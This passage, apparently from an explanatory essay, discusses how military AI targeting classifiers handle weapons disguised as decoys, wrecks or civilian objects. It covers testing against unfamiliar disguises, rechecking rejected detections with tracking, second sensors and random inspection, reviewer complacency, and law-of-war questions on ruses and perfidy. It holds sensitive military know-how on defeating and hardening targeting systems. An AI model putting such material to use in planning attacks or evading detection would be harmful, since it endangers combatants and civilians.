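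Results should also be reported separately for each type of disguise, such as canvas covers, shed-like shells, fake battle damage and copied decoy flaws. Developers could train on all but one type and test on the one left out, repeating this for each type. If a classifier rejects 5 percent of tanks under familiar canvas but 50 percent of those under an unfamiliar shell, it has mostly learned to recognize tanks under canvas rather than disguised tanks in general. Training may still help against unfamiliar disguises. Sehwag and colleagues found that training on a few altered unknown images could improve resistance even to altered images from collections left out of training, although their attacks worked in the opposite direction, making unknown objects look known.

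Such tests need many vehicles. If a classifier rejects none of 30 independently disguised tanks, its true rejection rate could still be almost 10 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent requires about 300 tanks with none rejected. Filming one tank 300 times would not be enough, because the results would not be independent.

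## What to do with objects the classifier rejects

Even a well-trained and well-tested classifier will sometimes reject a real weapon. The harm depends on what the system does next. It can delete the object from the operator's display, lower its priority, send a sensor for a second look or pass the image to a person. Deletion takes the least effort but is the most dangerous, because nobody knows there was anything to check.

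Suppose drones pass a disguised gun ten times, and on each pass the classifier has a 30 percent chance of recognising it. If the passes are independent, the chance of recognising it at least once is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 percent.

A system that stores the first rejection and then skips the spot has only one chance, so the figure stays at 30 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, since a disguise that works once tends to work again. But deleting rejected detections also destroys the record needed to count such mistakes or add the picture to the training set.

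Lower priority can have the same result. If 300 objects arrive each day, analysts have time for 250, and rejected objects always go to the bottom, nobody will ever look at the last 50.

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, was using this kind of filtering when a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed North America in February 2023. Its commander, General Glen VanHerck, said its radars used "velocity gates" to remove slow objects as clutter, DefenseScoop reported. Filters for size and altitude also kept wildlife and clouds from triggering alerts, according to FlightGlobal. After the balloon's crossing, NORAD adjusted the gates to report objects that it had previously filtered out, and between 10 and 12 February it shot down three more objects.

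American intelligence also knew of four earlier Chinese balloons, from 2016 to 2020, that military surveillance had missed. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) reports that VanHerck attributed this to a "domain awareness gap". The phrase could mean that the filters rejected the balloons, but it could equally mean that the radars never detected them. There is also no sign that China designed the balloons to exploit the filters. Even without such a design, a surveillance balloon can blend in with weather balloons, nearly 1,000 of which are launched around the world every day, as a Chinese diplomat pointed out afterwards.

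Scott Clancy, a retired Canadian major general, said in PBS's *U.S. reveals new details about flying objects* that unfiltered radar data can overwhelm the operators, which is why the filters were there. Unfiltered detections can overwhelm the operators of a targeting system too, so the system needs a way to keep rejected detections without showing them all to a person.

### Three labels in place of one

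A single reject label lumps together objects that call for different treatment. A designer could split it into three.

| Label | Whether to strike | What the system does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probable decoy | Probably lawful, usually a waste | Keeps a track and looks again after any sign of activity |
| Probable civilian or protected object | No | Keeps it on the map for anyone planning a strike nearby |
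| Unknown | Not yet | Requests another look by a set time |

Deleting civilian objects would be a particularly bad mistake. A commander who wants to hit a launcher has to weigh the expected harm to nearby civilians and their property, and cannot do so if the software has removed the farmhouse next to the launcher from the display.

If the classifier rejects an object only because it cannot distinguish a tank from a troop carrier, none of these labels applies, because the object is a target either way.

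The split also lets an opponent choose which label to seek, and he will presumably pick the one that brings the least scrutiny. If the system rechecks 30 percent of unknown objects each day, 10 percent of probable decoys and 2 percent of probable civilian objects, he has a strong reason to disguise a tank as a civilian object, such as a barn. The classifier's owner can reduce that incentive by checking all three groups at similar rates. Objects labeled civilian should be protected from attack, but they can still be rechecked.

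### Watching for movement, signals and fire

A track is a running record of where an object is, when sensors last observed it and each label the classifier has given it. If the system keeps tracks for rejected objects, it can reconsider a rejection when the object does something dummies seldom do, such as drive off, transmit or fire.

In the earlier example, a single convincing shot multiplied the odds that a gun was real by 30. If the classifier had given the gun a 1 percent chance of being real, the shot would raise that to 23 percent. With the earlier floor of 4.8 percent, it would rise to 60 percent. Some of these alarms will come from actual decoys, because crews like those tending Ukraine's fake Patriots move them around. A reopened case should therefore get another look before anyone considers a strike.

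A targeting system has to keep an object's track history when its label changes. The software in the Uber test car erased a pedestrian's history each time it reclassified her. A targeting system with the same flaw would lose the record that an object now labeled a shed had driven into the field the night before.

Labels should also expire, because an enemy can swap dummies for real guns overnight, as the British did at Munassib. If the enemy does this at 2 percent of sites each night and leaves the guns there, a site left unobserved for ten nights has an 18 percent chance of holding a real weapon.

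Tracking uses a lot of sensor time. Two 30-second looks a day at each of 1,000 rejected objects would take almost 17 hours, not counting travel between them. Tracking also reacts late, because a gun may not reveal itself until it fires, and a launcher waiting for missiles may show no activity for weeks.

The 2023 balloon shows both the value of waiting and the objection to it. NORAD learned of it on 27 January and followed it for eight days before shooting it down off South Carolina. President Biden said the delay had given intelligence agencies time to assess the balloon and had kept debris from falling on people. James Bezan, a Canadian opposition politician, asked what would have happened if it had carried a weapon. NORAD already believed the balloon was for surveillance and posed no physical threat, whereas someone watching a suspected decoy does not know whether it poses one.

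### A second kind of sensor

A second look with the same camera may simply repeat the first mistake, so a different kind of sensor seems more promising. The chance that a disguise fools both is

P(both fooled) = P(first fooled) × P(second fooled | first fooled).

Suppose a canvas cover fools a camera 80 percent of the time. If a thermal sensor then fails on 30 percent of the vehicles that fooled the camera, the disguise beats both sensors 24 percent of the time. But a crew that covers its vehicle carefully may also let the engine cool. If that raises the thermal sensor's failure rate on those vehicles to 90 percent, the disguise beats both sensors 72 percent of the time, only 8 percentage points less often than it beats the camera alone.

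Only the second factor matters when the system uses the thermal sensor solely on objects the camera has rejected. A manufacturer's figure for ordinary tanks could be badly misleading, because the tanks that reach the second sensor are those whose crews tried to disguise them. Testers would have to record the same disguised vehicles with both sensors and count how often both fail.

Radar might reveal metal under a cover, but a decoy with reflectors can produce a similar echo, and the system would then need finer detail to tell the decoy from real equipment. A sensor that measures one of the cues that are hard to hide would probably be more useful.

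Even a good second sensor produces many false alarms when disguised weapons are rare. If 1,000 rejected objects include 10 disguised weapons, a sensor that recognises 70 percent of the weapons and wrongly flags 10 percent of everything else will produce 7 correct flags and 99 false ones. An analyst can review all 106 images in a day, and should do so before the army strikes anything. Striking the seven weapons, once the analyst confirms them, could be enough to make disguise unprofitable. The owner stops gaining once d + k/L reaches 1, which at 70 percent recognition happens when a disguise costs 30 percent of what a strike would cost the owner.

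### Inspecting a random sample

Random inspection, unlike tracking and second sensors, doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what will reveal a disguised weapon. The army takes a random sample of the rejected objects and examines each one as thoroughly as it can, however harmless it looks.

Suppose the classifier rejects 1,000 objects a day, the same 10 disguised weapons are always among them, and inspectors check a fresh 5 percent each day without making mistakes. Each weapon has a 95 percent chance of escaping inspection on any one day, so the chance of finding at least one is

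1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent in one day,

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent in five days.

Inspecting 50 rejected objects a day works well for discovering that the enemy is disguising weapons, but poorly for finding each one. After five days, each weapon has a 77 percent chance of remaining undiscovered, so inspectors would probably still have missed seven or eight of the ten.

If inspectors recognise only half of the disguised weapons they examine, the chance of finding at least one drops to 22 percent in a day and 72 percent in five. A week without a discovery also doesn't rule out disguised weapons. After 250 faultless inspections that find nothing, their share could still be as high as 1.2 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

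Random checks work best against equipment that stays put. Even if the chance of inspection is only 5 percent a day, a launcher that spends 20 days under the same cover has a 64 percent chance of being inspected at least once. This is useful because idle equipment shows the fewest signs of activity that a tracking system could detect.

An army should probably spend most of its inspections on rejected objects that look suspicious, since this can find more weapons per inspection, but it should choose some objects at random. If inspectors check only suspicious objects, they cannot estimate how many weapons the classifier is missing overall, and an opponent may learn what makes an object look suspicious. The random inspections also supply pictures for retraining that were not chosen for looking suspicious.

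At six minutes each, 50 inspections take five hours of an analyst's day. Inspecting all 1,000 would take 100 hours, the work of about 13 people on eight-hour shifts.

### Reviewers who trust the label

Analysts can review the rejected objects, but public research seems to contain no measurement of how often they catch a military classifier's wrong rejections. They may miss many because wrong rejections are rare. In the example above, 990 of the 1,000 rejections are correct, so a reviewer who agrees with every one is right 99 percent of the time and finds no weapons. Someone who checks 50 a day will have no weapons to find on about three days out of five. After a few weeks, that person could easily start approving rejections without studying the images.

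One remedy is to hide the classifier's label and ask reviewers to name the object from the image alone. Another is to mix pictures of known disguised vehicles into the queue. If reviewers catch 60 percent of those and also find three disguised enemy weapons in a month, the images they reviewed probably contained about five. This estimate assumes the planted vehicles are as hard to recognise as the enemy's, and the army may not know whether they are. The system would also have to keep the planted pictures off the list of live targets.

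*Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), a legal study, argues that people must exercise their own judgement in carrying out obligations under the law of war, even when they use AI. It tries to identify the mental tasks this involves, using proportionality in attacks and the detention of civilians as examples. This supports asking the human reviewer for a judgement rather than just a click, though it doesn't show whether that judgement will be good.

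Review also delays a decision, and a mobile launcher may leave in the meantime. A sensible compromise might be for the software to handle objects where a mistake would matter little, while the reviewer checks those near the decision threshold and the random sample.

### Clutter includes civilians

The earlier game contained only weapons and decoys, so the striker lost only ammunition by hitting everything. Real clutter includes houses, farm machinery and buses. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 rejected objects are civilian. An army that struck all 1,000 would destroy 30 civilian objects for each disguised weapon.

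The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which adds to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes its text. The protocol bound 175 states as of June 2025, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Many of its rules also bind other states as customary law, though states disagree about which ones.

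Only military objectives may be attacked. The Protocol defines them as objects that make an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage. The judges in the 2003 Galić case called this definition widely accepted, as quoted by Case Matrix Network. Article 51 bans attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and the whole set of objects the classifier rejected is not a specific military objective, even if some of the objects in it are.

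If an attacker is unsure whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house or school, for military action, the Protocol also requires him to presume that the enemy is not. A similar presumption protects people. The rule for objects does not cover everything a classifier might call unknown. For example, a shape under canvas in a field may have no identifiable normal civilian purpose. But Article 57 still requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the shape is a military objective. If a drone with a thermal camera is nearby and available, a second look is arguably a legal duty.

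The Pentagon's 2015 Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy. The 2023 revision instead instructed commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates otherwise. In another Lieber Institute commentary, a lawyer who had advised on targeting objected that some doubt almost always exists and that the new text did not state how much certainty would overcome the presumption. This is also a problem for a classifier's designer, who has to choose a numerical threshold that the law does not supply.

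The Department of Defense said at the time that the law did not stop commanders from acting quickly on a good-faith assessment of what they knew. That is reasonable, but it gives an army another reason to keep its rejected detections, because a commander can hardly assess a farmhouse in good faith if the software has hidden it from him.

The attacker still has all of these duties when an opponent disguises weapons as civilian objects. Under Article 51, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff took a more permissive view of area attacks when they reviewed the Protocol in the 1980s. Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* quotes their view that, if camouflage made it impossible to distinguish military objectives from the surrounding civilian population, a ban on treating separate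 targets as one would not prevent an attack on the whole area where the target was believed to be. Even on that reading, the attacker needs some reason beyond a classifier's rejection to believe that a target is there, and the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive.

### Ruses and perfidy

An army that makes its tank look like a decoy breaks none of these rules. Article 37 permits ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without inviting him to rely on legal protection, and it lists camouflage and decoys as examples. An enemy who spares the disguised tank does so because he thinks it is worthless, and the law does not require him to spare decoys.

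Perfidy, by contrast, means inviting an enemy to believe that he must grant protection under the law of war, with the intention of betraying that belief. Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, and its examples include pretending to be a civilian. Suppose soldiers disguise a gun truck as a civilian delivery van, drive it up to a checkpoint and open fire. If they kill or wound someone because the guards took them for civilians, that is perfidy. If the same disguise only helps the truck avoid an air strike on its way to a depot, the article's wording does not seem to cover it, since nobody has been killed, injured or captured through the deception.

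Lawyers still disagree about some cases in between. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* opens with the dispute over whether the 2008 killing of the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus was lawful. He was reportedly killed by a bomb in what appeared to be a civilian vehicle. According to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, the United States has suggested that deception about protected status may be permissible for some purposes, such as capturing enemy personnel.

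Other rules apply whether or not anyone gets hurt. Article 38 forbids improper use of the red cross, so an army may not paint one on a tank, even just to hide it. Article 51 forbids using the presence of civilians to shield military objectives, which could make it unlawful to park a tank disguised as a shed among occupied houses.

When a disguise deceives software, it is harder to say what the deceiver invited his enemy to believe. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, imagines soldiers wearing sunglasses with a pattern that makes an autonomous tank label them as Red Cross staff. He considers it an open question whether deceiving only a machine is still perfidy, and whether it matters that the soldiers cannot see the label and know only that the glasses work. Kwik belongs to a group drafting a manual on the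 law of AI in warfare, a project that runs from 2025 to 2027, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *Jonathan Kwik*.

The second question would come up often with disguised weapons. A crew might try one cover after another until drones leave its vehicle alone, without learning whether the software had labelled it a decoy or an ambulance. With separate reject labels, the drone's owner would have a record of which label was applied, although that would not prove what the crew intended.

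This kind of disguise endangers civilians whether or not it is legal. If enough weapons pass for barns, the enemy will start to suspect that real barns are weapons. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses*, a law journal article, similarly describes the perfidy rule as meant to keep abuse of the law's protections from eroding the law itself. Weapons that pass for decoys do much less of this damage, because they mainly make the enemy more willing to shoot at decoys.

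### A tank that poses as a wreck

A working tank disguised as a wreck is harder to classify as a ruse or as perfidy, because Article 37 doesn't mention wrecks in its examples of either.

The argument for calling fake battle damage a ruse is that a wrecked tank has no legal protection of its own, and attackers ignore it for the same reason they ignore a dummy. On this view, fake damage is a form of camouflage.

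Disguising a tank as a wreck raises a legal difficulty when it implies that the crew is wounded. Article 41 protects people too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act, and Article 37 lists pretending to be incapacitated by wounds as an example of perfidy. A tank that seems to have rusted in a ditch for a month does not suggest that anyone inside is hurt. But a tank might stop under fire and pour out smoke while a crewman slumps in the hatch as if wounded. If it then kills a soldier who held his fire to spare the crewman, the case for perfidy is strong.

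Many disguises would fall between these two, such as a tank that looks freshly hit but shows no people. An enemy might spare it because it seems useless, or because he thinks helpless survivors are inside. Much should depend on which belief the crew meant to create. A classifier that rejects the tank holds neither belief, which again raises Kwik's question about deceiving machines.

The classifier's owner should probably treat an apparent wreck like a probable decoy and keep tracking it. Anyone visible in or around it needs a separate assessment, since wounded soldiers have protection that the vehicle does not. Once sensor data show that the wreck is a working tank, it is a military objective, whether or not the disguise was lawful.
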